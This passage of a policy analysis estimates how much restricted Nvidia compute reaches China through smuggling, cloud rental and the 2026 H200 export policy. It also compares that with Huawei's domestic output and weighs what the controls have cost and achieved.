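The largest public estimate of diversion comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on the firm's data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is roughly 1.1 million H100s, assuming each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so if many of the chips were new, their computing power would equal that of more H100s.

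That is about 13 times Horinger's capacity and more than Huawei will make in 2026, but only about 5% of Nvidia's output for the year. Nearly all of Nvidia's chips go elsewhere, but the rest still add a lot to China's supply, so whether the controls look leaky depends on the comparison.

Some of China's own chips are also evidence of leakage. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI. CNAS reports that Huawei probably used Sophgo as a front company to buy nearly three million TSMC-made dies for an earlier Ascend chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, which would make later chips a better test of what China can produce alone.

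Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that cloud providers don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the US government. It adds that renters could use Nvidia's newest chips, which they could not legally import. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that BIS was mapping these rentals in August, after the release of Kimi K3. BIS gave no figure for them when it announced its November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

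A ChinaTalk writer estimated China's total computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds. The follow-up article to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts that a colleague then estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the second estimate relied on more guesswork and its author already knew the first.

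Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in early November that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The rise suggests that supply had tightened. How much of a premium buyers were paying, if any, depends on how many chips the rack holds, since 72 of them would cost about $2.9 million at Epoch AI's rough figure of $40,000 each. Nvidia had also told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers. It would have had little reason to set this quota unless some partners got most of their business from Chinese customers.

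### What the H200 policy could add

The January 2026 policy legalized exports to China of H200-class chips, which smugglers had been supplying in smaller numbers. It caps these exports at half the number sold to American customers. CNAS estimated that this would allow 850,000 H200s to go to China if American customers had bought 85% of the about two million that Nvidia had sold. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. It could reach 2.3 million if the government also licensed the other chip types that the rule newly permits, such as the H100.

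In January, CNAS described the 900,000 chips the rule would allow as more than twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026, which it put at 390,000 by averaging two forecasts. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000, so the policy now looks closer to doubling China's supply than tripling it. CFR has warned that exports of three million H200s would exceed what China could make itself until 2028 or 2029, but the rule's limit is far lower.

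These figures are upper limits. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. CNAS also doubts that the conditions on buyers can be enforced, because they would require a Chinese cloud company to screen its customers even when its government wanted it not to.

A common unit makes the sizes easier to compare:

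| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| All compute available to China | 2.7 million | ChinaTalk |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | Cottier and Bye |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | at least 1.1 million | converted from Nanos and colleagues |
| Most that the H200 policy allows | 0.9 to 2.3 million | CNAS |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 million | Epoch AI |
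| Horinger | 0.08 million | Cottier and Bye |

The rows overlap, because ChinaTalk's total already includes smuggled chips and Huawei's earlier output.

### What the controls have cost

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, Geopolitechs reports. The drop equals about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue, which still rose 50% from a year earlier to $33.8 billion. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to customers outside China.

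When factories are full, export controls cost American companies less than their lost Chinese sales suggest. TSMC's chief executive said before the H200 policy that its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and the main memory makers had sold out their production for 2026. While supply is this short, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it would have made for China. The exceptions are chips designed for the Chinese market and already built. The loss could be more serious later if supply catches up with demand and Chinese customers have become used to Huawei.

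The November rule quickly affected cloud companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December. That would have paid for about 270,000 H100s for three years if all of it was chip rental at $1.80 an hour, the price Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100. Rental prices are usually higher, so the money would usually have rented fewer chips. Some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators obtain licences, and operators can rent idle chips to other customers.

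No such estimate exists for the harm to relations with partner countries. When BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, SemiAnalysis expected it to disrupt data-centre projects in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East. It thought that total chip shipments might hardly change, because large American companies would take over the projects or build elsewhere, so the host countries would have borne much of the loss. Malaysia and Brazil are among the five countries that the November rule singles out again. The H200 policy is awkward too, CNAS points out, because the assurance that exporters must give about American orders doesn't cover orders from allies.

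### Huawei's growth

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make nearly twice as many in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 production of this chip. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the cluster would be roughly as powerful as Horinger is now.

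In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. This shows that Huawei's chips are good enough for large-scale inference. Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without serious faults. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. But the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

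### What if there had been no controls?

How much of the gap in computing power is due to the controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. If it had bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have gained 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, far more than ChinaTalk's estimate of everything China has, and the controls would have had a large effect. If it had bought a twentieth, it would have gained 1.15 million, about what smugglers may already have delivered, and the effect would be much smaller.

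There are reasons to doubt the larger figure. Even without controls, American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones (Stanford's index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion), and China's push for self-reliance might have limited imports.

It is hard to say whether Huawei would be stronger or weaker without the controls. It could have used TSMC's best manufacturing and Korean memory, which would have made its chips much better. But its customers could also have bought Nvidia's chips, and some of them use Huawei's now only because they can't. The American side of the comparison would have changed too, because factories were full and many of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

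The effect on models is more indirect. If controls cut the compute in the largest Chinese training runs to a third of what it would have been, the formula above implies that they added three to seven months to the lag. If they cut it to half, the formula implies two to five months. Those estimates are plausible, but they depend on the assumed cut, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's record of the lag begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it provides no earlier baseline for comparison.

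People who argue about these numbers often have a stake in them. Anthropic, which wanted BIS to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips. Nvidia opposed the rule and wants Chinese customers. The US government now has a financial interest too, because it collects 25% on H200 sales to China. Either side can also cite a high estimate of smuggling, as proof that controls fail or as a reason to enforce them better.

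CSIS makes perhaps the most careful case for leaky controls. It argues that they are meant to raise the barrier to entry until a patchwork of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips is no longer enough, and were never meant to be a perfect embargo. On this view, China's ability to match today's training runs doesn't show that the policy has failed. But CSIS assumes that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. The largest known training run only doubled in the 19 months after Grok-3, and if growth stays that slow, the patchwork may be enough for much longer than CSIS expects.

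### What this says about a training cutoff

All of these results come from limits on chips and the machines that make them, so they don't show that a training-compute cutoff would have slowed China. BIS never enforced the 10^26 control on model weights, so nobody knows how many licences developers would have requested, or whether they would have stopped training just short of the cutoff to avoid needing one.

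The chip data help show how much the weight control could have achieved. If Horinger can perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, China can train a model with that much compute itself and doesn't need to import one. The best open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, so withholding the weights of a typical closed model would preserve a lead of about four months. The benefit could be greater for an unusual ability, such as Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits, which Kimi K3 did not match three months later.

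The data-centre cutoff of November 2026 is too new to have a record. The 90-day period for existing suppliers ends on 17 February 2027. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run their models overseas. That would be consistent with a limit that is harder to avoid for training than for inference. Sites such as Horinger would then have to take on the training that Chinese companies had been doing on rented Nvidia chips.
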